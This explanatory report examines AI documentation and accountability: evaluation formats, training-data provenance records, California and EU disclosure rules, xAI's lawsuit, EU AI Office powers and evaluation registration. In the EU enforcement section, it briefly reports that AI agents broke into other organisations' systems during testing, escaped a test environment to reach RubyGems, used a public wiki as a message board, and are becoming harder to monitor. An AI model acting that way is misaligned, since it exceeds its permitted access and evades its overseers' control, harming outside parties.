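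The number of formats is a problem because a company could pick whichever makes its report look most complete. Reuel and colleagues compare their Evaluation Cards with 15 earlier formats and tools, and warn that "coordination problems are not solved by adding another standard in isolation". Evaluation Cards are also another standard, although they take most of their content from existing sources.

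Most of these formats can work together because they describe different things. An Eval Factsheet can describe ClauseCheck, an EvalCard can list Alder 2's scores, and an Audit Card can cover the outside firm. But the formats lack shared field names and definitions that would make "attempts" or "third-party" mean the same thing everywhere. Agreeing on these would probably help readers more than agreeing on a single form, and it would also make the forms easier to fill in automatically.

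Fixed rules can also become outdated quickly. A list of required settings from 2022 would probably have left out reasoning effort, which now changes many scores. The EU's computation threshold may soon cover far more companies than its drafters intended. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years, and recommend reviewing the safety chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is a long time in this field, but companies also need rules stable enough to plan around.

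A standard could make some fields permanent, such as the number of questions, the number of attempts and the name of the evaluator, because readers will need them whatever the next generation of models looks like. It could keep the technical settings in a separate list that experts update often. Findings also go out of date, so Staufer and colleagues want each audit report to specify what would make it obsolete, such as substantial further training or a change to the surrounding software. If Alder 2's record included this, the law firm would know when to stop relying on the 81%.

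## Records of where training data came from

The overlap check in Alder 2's record works only because the fictional company knows exactly what it trained on. Real training data is often handled by several people or organizations first, and anyone who copies, filters or rewrites it can leave out information about its history. A provenance record documents that history, including where the data came from, the terms of its use, and how people changed it before training.

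The record must identify the source precisely enough for someone else to find the same material, so "public web pages" is not enough. It needs the collection date because websites change their terms, and because a test question written after that date cannot be in the data. It must cover both the licence, which sets out what the owner allows, and the consent of the people the data came from. A forum may have the right to license its members' posts even though the members never agreed to their use in training a model. The record also needs the filtering steps and a label showing whether a person or a model produced the material. If a dataset is derived from others, its record must link to theirs so that the next user can find the information they contain.

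### How one missing link hides two problems

The three datasets below are invented. Each was built from the one above it.

| Dataset | Contents | What its record states |
|---|---|---|
| HarbourQA | 2,000 physics questions written by teachers; a 500-question benchmark uses 200 of them | Non-commercial research only; identifies the 200 benchmark questions |
| StudyMix | HarbourQA plus 98,000 questions from textbooks that are out of copyright | Any use allowed; names the textbooks but not HarbourQA |
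| TutorChat | 100,000 conversations that a language model wrote, one from each StudyMix question | Any use allowed; written by a model from StudyMix |

A company that wants to train a commercial model on TutorChat reads its record and follows the link to StudyMix, but can trace the data no further. Both licences allow any use. Everything in TutorChat's record about its origins is true, and the company has been careful, but it still trains on 2,000 conversations based on questions that the teachers released only for non-commercial research. Lawyers might disagree about whether the teachers' terms still apply to a reworded question, but the company does not know that it needs to ask them.

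The company also searches TutorChat for the benchmark's questions and finds none, because the language model reworded them. Suppose the trained model answers 60% of unfamiliar questions correctly and 95% of the 200 it has practised. Its benchmark score will be (0.6 × 300 + 0.95 × 200) / 500, or 74%, which is 14 points too high. If StudyMix had linked to HarbourQA, and TutorChat had included the source question for each conversation, the company could have avoided both problems by deleting 2% of the data.

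### Datasheets and the licence audit

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that dataset creators supply a standard datasheet, like the ones electronics manufacturers provide to describe how a component behaves and how to use it. The datasheet contains questions about why the creators built the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it, and who maintains it. The creators answer these questions themselves, in ordinary prose, so a datasheet for StudyMix could look complete and still omit HarbourQA.

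In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and legal experts, published an audit of the surviving records of where training data came from. The auditors examined more than 1,800 text datasets of the kind developers use to refine a model after pretraining. They traced each dataset to its original paper, code or web page, recorded its sources, creators and licence, and compared that licence with the one listed on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the error rate for licences was above 50%.

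Errors like these compound along a chain of datasets. If each dataset had an independent 30% chance of showing its licence, all three licences in a chain of three would be shown only 2.7% of the time. The audit also covered the easier part of the problem, because its datasets had identifiable creators who had usually written something about their work. A web crawl collects pages from millions of owners, most of whom have never stated any terms for training.

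### Two laws that require a summary

Datasheets were voluntary, but California and the European Union now require developers to publish information about training data. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to FindLaw's copy of the law, developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that includes:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
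3. the number of data points, which can be a range;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why;
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues;
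11. when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated.

The law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones. It exempts only systems for security, systems for flying aircraft, and national security or defence systems that only a federal body can use.

The EU's rule requires developers of general-purpose AI models to fill in a template and publish the result, whereas the Model Documentation Form does not have to be public. According to Kerr-Shaw, Simon and colleagues in *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance*, the template is also mandatory for every developer, unlike the code of practice. Open-source models are not exempt.

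The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires more detail about some sources than others. For each type of data, such as text or images, a developer must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used. For web pages it collected itself, it must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The template requires much less detail about licensed data because the owners already know about the deal.

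| Field | Full provenance record | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Exact location and version of each item | Sources or owners, at a high level | Large public datasets by name; top crawled domains; no names for licensed data |
| Date | When each item was collected and each change made | Collection period and first use | Latest collection date; period of crawling |
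| Licence | Terms for each item | Whether any data was bought, licensed or protected | Whether commercial licences exist and for which types of content |
| Consent | Who agreed to what, and who later withdrew | Whether personal information is included | Whether user data is included; how the developer respects opt-outs |
| Filtering | The code or rules, and what they removed | Whether the developer processed the data, and why | Measures to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content |
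| Human or synthetic | A label on each item, naming any model used | Whether the developer used synthetic data | Names of the models used, if they are on the market; a description of others |
| Parents | A link from each dataset to those behind it | Not required | Links to the summaries of earlier models, but not between datasets |

The EU template comes closer to a full record, especially on crawled websites and synthetic data. But a developer that had trained on TutorChat could complete either form honestly without mentioning HarbourQA. The Commission deliberately left individual works out of the template, reasoning that the AI Act requires only a summary and that developers are entitled to protect trade secrets.

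### What OpenAI's disclosures reveal

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words long and covers all the company's systems together. It confirms that OpenAI uses "data that may be protected by copyright", as well as personal information, synthetic data, and material from users and partners. It describes the processing as "a variety of techniques". An author can learn from it that OpenAI probably trains on some copyrighted work, but not whose work it is or which model used it.

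Anthropic's version follows the numbered items and explains more, but Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) found that neither company identified specific datasets. Goodwin expected other developers to base their disclosures on these two.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and follows the EU template. It puts the training data at more than 10 trillion tokens of text, a billion images, and a million hours each of audio and video. It names the company's crawler (GPTBot) and three earlier models that generated synthetic data. The only training dataset it names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

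That list of public datasets is surprisingly short. OpenAI also ticked the boxes for public image, audio and video datasets, but named none of them. If no public image dataset passed the 3% threshold, OpenAI must have used at least 34, since 33 datasets of 3% each make up only 99%. That is possible, but the list may also be incomplete.

OpenAI's answer on websites is even less useful. In the field for domain names, it listed kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "document-hosting and sharing services". The Commission's instructions for that field ask for the top 10% of domains and suggest a downloadable file, so the Commission doesn't appear to have wanted a list of categories, though OpenAI could point out that the Commission's notice also mentions a "summarised narrative form".

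The template offers two answers to its question about commercial licences, "yes" and "no". OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it, explaining that it enters into broad partnerships that may include access to private archives.

Suppose a photographer wants to know whether OpenAI trained Astra on the pictures on her website. She can learn from the summary that OpenAI collected images from the web and that its crawler is designed to obey robots.txt, the file site owners use to tell crawlers what not to access. She cannot learn whether OpenAI collected images from her site. Even a full list of the top 10% of domains would probably leave out a small personal site. The European Commission recommends that developers answer questions about unlisted domains, but this is voluntary, and OpenAI does not offer to do so in Astra's summary.

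The dates would not help her much either. The EU summary gives the crawling period as "approximately March 2013" to May 2026, while the California disclosure says OpenAI started collecting data in about 2018. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so the 2013 date may refer to the age of the pages or to material someone else collected. If she blocked GPTBot last year, she cannot tell whether OpenAI also removed older copies of her pictures.

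Astra's summary gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date, so evaluators can test the model more safely with questions written after that date than with older ones. However, the summary applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", and a later release may have newer data. OpenAI also reports that it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work. This is a good reason for caution about Astra's scores on office tasks, but it does not show whether any training example matches a test question.

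### Smaller developers published first

The EU duty to publish a summary of training content began in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce it. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that they had found no summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller organisations and a similar document from Microsoft without the official title. They scored all five against 242 criteria for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether readers can find it and act on it).

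| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft responded to a question about its data sources in its document with the sentence "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The Apertus summary shows that developers can complete the template properly, though a project that is open about its data has less to lose by doing so.

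The scores are best read as a measure of how well each developer filled in the form, and a high score can still leave a reader with little information. Bria AI, for example, trained only on licensed data. The template asks very little about such data, and Blankvoort and colleagues did not penalise Bria for questions that did not apply. They designed the criteria themselves. One of them did the initial scoring, and another checked it.

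Publication has since become more common. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the same research group, the AI Accountability Lab, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to lack one.

OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to generate training data for Astra. Under the template, developers should link to the summary of any model used this way, but Astra's summary includes only GPT-5.5's name, with no link to its summary.

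### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued California's attorney general three days before AB 2013 took effect. The company's choice of datasets, and the way it uses them, are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that forcing it to publish them would take its property without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution. It also argues that the law is too vague and compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment.

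AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, separates two versions of xAI's property claim. One is that the state is seizing the secrets outright, and Hattingh knows of no case in which a company has won that argument about a trade secret. The more conventional version is that the law interferes with the secrets so heavily that it effectively takes them. To judge that version, a court would weigh the economic harm, the public purpose, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information private.

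Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would do much harm, since a company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing a new filtering method. xAI replied on appeal that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. That is plausible for a source that nobody else has thought of, but much less so for "publicly available data". xAI has a stronger objection to the law applying back to 2022. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, but a company cannot choose to stay out of a market it entered years ago.

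The free-speech argument depends largely on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. California wants an easier test because it regards the summaries as factual information about a product.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement of California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), Bernal also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but that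 was not enough for an injunction.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that one judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), which supports California, argues that xAI has already complied "without apparent harm to its business".

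The statute does not settle how much detail a "high-level summary" needs, so a win for California could leave the disclosures as vague as they are now. If a page as general as OpenAI's is enough, xAI has little to fear, but California's claim that such pages help the public compare systems is hard to believe. If the law requires companies to name their datasets, the public would learn far more, but xAI's fear of copying would be more reasonable.

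### Do lists of contents hide the choices behind them?

More detailed records might not be enough. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why the material is there or how anyone could contest its inclusion. Companies do not disclose how their crawlers find and prioritise pages, and research suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Orr also objects that documentation turns a messy series of judgements into a tidy story afterwards, which hides that people could have chosen differently.

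An example supports Orr. Suppose a crawl contains 980 English pages for every 20 in Swahili, and a quality filter keeps 60% of the English pages but only 20% of the Swahili ones. The final dataset has 588 English pages for every four in Swahili, so Swahili's share falls from 2% to 0.7%. A list of contents would show the 0.7%, and a reader might assume that the crawl found little Swahili. The reader would need to know about the filter to see that the developer caused most of the shortage, and would need to know the reasons for the filter to argue that the developer should change it.

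The objection is weaker for other readers. An author who wants to know whether a company copied a book needs the list of contents much more than the reason the book was included. An evaluator checking whether test questions were in the training data needs the list too. Orr's examples of vague disclosures show that summaries fail, but they can't show whether full lists would, because developers have hardly begun to publish them.

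The record can also include the developer's choices. Gebru and colleagues included the creators' motives and methods in their datasheet from the start. To avoid the tidy story that Orr describes, a developer could log each filter when it applies it, with the reason, the alternatives it tried and the amount removed. This would take little effort at the time, but the log would be difficult to reconstruct honestly a year later. Companies have a better trade-secret argument for hiding these logs than for hiding a list of sources, because rivals could learn from the logs how to filter. A regulator or an outside evaluator may therefore have to read them in confidence.

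### Finding a test question in ten trillion tokens

Hattingh suggests that information about training data could help people judge whether a model was trained on the questions used to test it. If a summary of the training data lists Common Crawl, and a benchmark's questions are on the open web, the model may have been trained on them. But the summary cannot show whether it was, because a benchmark is far too small to appear in one.

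If each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond were 150 tokens long, the benchmark would total about 30,000 tokens, or three parts in a billion of a 10-trillion-token training set. If half of that training set came from public text datasets, the EU template would require the developer to name only those with more than 150 billion tokens, five million times the size of the benchmark. Filtering complicates matters further, because the developer may have removed the questions from the original crawl, or a later dataset may have put them back.

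Somebody therefore has to search the training data itself for test questions. A common method is to cut each question into short overlapping strings of words and look for the same strings in the data. The developer can run the search itself, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but readers have to trust the results unless it also publishes the data. An outside evaluator could instead run the search on the developer's computers and take away only the number of matches.

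An evaluator that wants to check whether a secret test appears in a developer's training data cannot hand over the questions without spoiling them. It can instead hash each string of words in the test and give the developer only the resulting codes. The developer hashes its training data in the same way and looks for matching codes. It can then identify the matching strings, which it already had, but it learns little about the rest of the test. The evaluator still needs some assurance that the developer searched all of its data, which it could get, for instance, by inspecting the training records on site.

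Exact matching would miss the reworded questions in TutorChat. Searching by meaning catches more of them but also flags other questions on the same subject, so someone has to read the results. With the links in a provenance record, an evaluator could trace TutorChat back to HarbourQA and know which 200 of the 100,000 conversations to read.

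## Whether documentation makes companies answerable: legal duties and results so far

Documentation makes a company answerable only if the company states something specific, someone outside can check it, a body with authority can demand an explanation, and a false or missing statement has a consequence. For example, an evaluator who knows which 200 of TutorChat's conversations to read still needs permission to read them, and someone has to act if the company's record turns out to be false.

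The chain fails if any part is missing. If the company behind Alder 2 had said only that the model "performs strongly on legal tasks", nobody could have disproved the claim. If it had published the 90% but withheld the number of attempts, lawyers might have doubted the comparison without being able to disprove it. And if a rival had disproved it but no authority had acted, the company could have left the claim on its website.

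### Where a voluntary model card falls short

A voluntary card can contain specific statements, but the company decides which ones to include and whether to give outsiders the means to check them. For example, OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, which readers cannot assess without the number of test items. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal. Developers also fund some of the outside evaluators.

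Voluntary model cards are weakest at making companies explain themselves and face consequences. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, British lawmakers accused it of a breach of trust. The accusation carried no penalty because the promise Google had broken was not legally binding.

A false statement in a voluntary document can break existing laws against deceiving customers. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused a small company, Workado, of advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text. The FTC also alleged that Workado had misdescribed the detector's training data. The FTC's order barred the company from making such claims without evidence and required it to notify customers.

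Every step in the chain worked in that case, which began with a published accuracy figure. The FTC would have had a harder case if Workado had instead called its detector "highly accurate", and probably no case if it had said nothing about accuracy. Consumer law generally penalizes an omission only when it makes the company's other statements misleading. New AI documentation laws therefore matter most for facts that companies would rather leave out.

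### What the EU can demand

Every developer of a general-purpose AI model sold in the EU must now keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules from 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm.

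The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also fine a company for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to an information request, or for refusing access to a model. So a company that hides a bad test result from the AI Office commits an offence by hiding it, even if the model itself breaks no rule.

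The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets the rules for inspections. Access can include the model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, and it can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. METR negotiated for similar access at Anthropic, but the Commission can order it by a deadline. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record its tests, which protects secret questions from a company that might train on them.

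The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. Before appointing them, it must consider any contract they have had with the model's developer, or another developer, in at least the previous 12 months. Most evaluators with experience of leading models will have had such a contract, so the Commission may have to choose between independence and expertise.

A developer facing a fine sees the preliminary findings and gets at least 21 days to respond in writing. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct it penalizes. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

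Trade secrets remain protected, but a company cannot declare everything secret. In formal proceedings, the Commission can require the company to justify each confidentiality claim and supply a short public description of every passage it removes. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential. After giving notice, the Commission can also publish material over the company's objection if the public interest is strong enough. In METR's November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic had the final say over redactions.

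### The first requests and what followed

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the office, writes that the requests were less simple than their title suggests. Developers of the most capable models got additional questions. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

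One set of requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published a training-data summary. A second set asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. Developers don't have to explain in a system card how they handle such recommendations, so the requests had already gone beyond checking existing documentation.

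Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined for ignoring a request from the Commission even if it has broken no other rule. According to Euractiv, the Commission would first send another request, and the company would risk a fine if it ignored that one too.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). Agents from both American companies had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found them insufficient. If that report is right, the case shows the value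 of the AI Office's legal power to require a better answer, which a journalist who finds a system card insufficient does not have.

The clearest alleged breach is OpenAI's failure to file an incident report. In May 2026 its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the AI Act requires, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). OpenAI did file a report about a different incident, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when that report arrived, although the law requires reports "without undue delay".

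In November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission had convened its panel of scientific advisers in October to discuss the same problem.

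So far, the EU has strengthened only the demand for an explanation. In late November, Uuk's newsletter still described the Commission as gathering information. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, told Soares's readers in September that information requests "on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act". That is true, but three months is a short time for an investigation, and a regulator that fined companies before reading their answers would probably lose in court.

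### Does the law reach a model still in testing?

The incidents exposed a dispute about when the duties begin. The Commission told Soares that they apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. The lawyers in Constantin's article say the Act exempts research and testing before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centered on when a company puts something on the market.

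The scope of the exemption matters for documentation because much of the evidence in this field comes from unreleased models. If the exemption is broad, a developer could refuse to explain what an internal model did to another company's servers, and the AI Office could examine only the version that later went on sale. The Commission's reading fits the danger better, because a model can cause harm before anyone sells it. But the companies have a reasonable argument based on the structure of the law, and a court may have to settle the dispute.

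Staffing is a more ordinary limit. Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe in June that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission announced 38 more people in July to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 work on safety, the safety staff would total 78. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

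In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups complain that the most demanding EU duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. A legal right to inspect models will have little effect unless people have time to use it.

The AI Office can learn about possible violations from people who work with the models. It has set up a confidential channel for employees who suspect a violation and another for downstream providers. An employee can tell the office about a test missing from the company's report, and a provider that built its product on a model with misleading documentation can now file a complaint.

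### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

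A system card, which companies used to publish voluntarily, can now satisfy the law's requirement for a report with each model. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

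In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

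Before SB 53, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise, but now the attorney general could ask a court to interpret the framework. The dispute also shows that a company has an advantage when it interprets an ambiguous passage it wrote itself, as OpenAI did.

SB 53 does not cover much of what a typical launch announcement says. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Alder 2's score against lawyers is unrelated to such risks, so consumer law would still govern a misleading comparison. Even for dangerous abilities, a summary need not include the prompt or the number of attempts. The law also excludes capable models trained with less computation than its threshold.

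California's penalties are small for the companies involved. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue would gain $5 million by hiding a bad result and has a 10% chance of being caught. The expected fine for one violation in California is at most $100,000, so the developer would profit from hiding the result. It would lose money under the EU's maximum penalty, which gives an expected fine of about €60 million. Actual penalties may be far below the maximum, but a company publicly found to have lied about safety would also lose customers and trust.

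New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with similar duties. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for an annual independent audit from 2028, the first in a US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

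| Law | What it adds to the chain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required documents, power to inspect models, large fines | Disputed reach over models in testing; few staff |
| California's SB 53 | A ban on false statements about catastrophic risk; a duty to follow published plans | Summaries can omit test settings; small fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Faster incident reports; higher fines for repeat violations | Does not apply until January 2027 |
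| Illinois's SB 315 | A yearly check by outsiders | Audits do not start until 2028 |

The audit could be the most important of the state duties, because under the others, outsiders can judge a company's statements only from its own summaries. Its value will depend on what the auditor is allowed to see. An auditor who reads the framework and interviews staff can confirm that a safety test took place, but needs the logs to rule out that the company ran it five times and reported only the best result.

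### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

All these laws are too new to have measurable effects, so the best evidence comes from the years when companies were mostly unaccountable. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, examines whether companies acted on risks that outsiders found. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 separate findings. They used the standards in developers' own safety frameworks to class 211 of these as evidence of a possible safety hazard in a particular developer's models.

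Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. The researchers documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and binding government action in one case.

The study counts a company as having acted on a finding only if it published a fix and linked it to that finding. Developers may fix weaknesses without saying so, sometimes with good reason, since announcing a fix can reveal the original weakness. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings that had no such published fix, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%, and the public record would look the same. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on how often companies did nothing useful, and is probably well above the true rate.

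It is still close to the right measure of accountability, though. An evaluator who reports a danger and hears nothing cannot tell whether the company quietly fixed the problem or ignored it, and neither can a customer. In each of these cases, someone had already published a specific finding but the company had no duty to reply, so more documentation alone would not have helped. The Belfer researchers compare AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and verifying the fix.

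Such a procedure could simply require the developer to tell the regulator within, for example, 60 days whether it accepted the finding, what it had changed, and how it knew the change worked. The public version could leave out the details of the repair. The Commission's August question about how developers handle outside recommendations is a first step toward such a procedure.

### What model cards changed on Hugging Face

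In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards that developers had published on Hugging Face without a legal duty to do so. Developers filled in the section on training most often. They filled in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, and these include the facts a critic would need.

Liang and colleagues also ran a trial in which they wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Weekly downloads of those models rose moderately. This is a useful answer to companies that see documentation only as a burden, because it suggests that users prefer a model they can understand.

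The trial provides much less evidence about accountability. The researchers wrote the cards, so no developer had to admit anything. Downloads show interest in a model but don't show whether anyone checked its card, and a well-presented card could raise downloads whether or not it was accurate. The models were also free and open, unlike the leading commercial ones. A better test would be to disclose a known weakness in some of the cards and see whether users of those models avoided it.

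### What happened when heart trials had to register

Medicine has a longer record of making researchers commit themselves before they see the results. Registration requires them to name a drug trial's main outcome in a public database before the trial begins. Trials measure many outcomes, such as heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and deaths, and researchers who choose the main one afterwards can pick whichever looks best. If a trial measures ten independent outcomes and the treatment does nothing, the chance that at least one appears significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

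In a 2015 paper, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before registration was required, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published afterwards. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But other things changed over the same decades. Ordinary care for heart disease improved, so a new treatment had to beat a stronger comparison. Researchers may have found the most effective drugs first. Trial methods and reporting standards also improved. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry sponsorship nor the use of placebos explained the drop, but they could not rule out everything else that changed over time. Stronger evidence would come from comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years, ideally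 with the requirement to register assigned at random.

The result is still a strong reason to try registration for AI, where developers have at least as much freedom to choose which results to report. A developer that compares a new model with its predecessor on 20 benchmarks has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant improvement, even if the new model is no better at anything.

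Registering an AI evaluation would work roughly as follows:

1. Before the final test, the developer files a plan with an independent registry. It names the exact model version, the benchmark, the prompt, the harness, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. For a safety test, it also gives the score that would delay the release.
2. The registry records the date. If the plan contains secrets, the developer can file only its hash and reveal the plan later, when anyone can confirm that it has not changed.
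3. The developer runs the test and reports the result by a deadline, whether good or bad, along with any departure from the plan.
4. If it reports nothing, the registry shows an empty entry next to the company's name.

The main difficulty is that a developer can run most benchmarks privately in a day, then register a plan that predicts results it already knows. Nobody can do this with a heart trial, which takes years and thousands of patients. To prevent it, an outside body could withhold new test questions until the developer has registered its plan. For other tests, the developer could declare how many earlier runs it had made, and a regulator with access to its logs could check.

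Developers also test constantly while they build a model, and registering every run would be pointless. The rule could cover only results that appear in a launch announcement or support a decision to release the model. Other results could go unregistered, as long as the company labels them exploratory if it publishes them.

### Performance or evidence?

Critics charge that documentation ends up being done for show. They say companies hire people to write longer and longer reports, which everyone involved can point to while the models stay the same. The vague training-data documents from Microsoft and OpenAI offer plenty of support for this charge. The Belfer figures suggest that even an outsider's warning often has no visible result.

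Even a statement published for show can give other people something to test. The FTC's case against Workado began with a percentage in an advertisement, and the Midas Project's accusation depended on a framework that OpenAI had published. METR could criticise Anthropic's statement about its research speed because the company had made it in public.

Both sides are describing real documents, but the documents differ mostly in how specific they are. Penalties can make them vaguer. If a company can be fined for a false number but not for a vague phrase, its lawyers will replace "81% on first attempts" with "strong results in internal testing". A law that bans false statements without requiring specific ones may therefore produce less information than no law at all, which is a danger with SB 53's summaries. A law can avoid this by requiring fields that are hard to answer vaguely, such as the number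 of attempts, and treating a blank as a violation.

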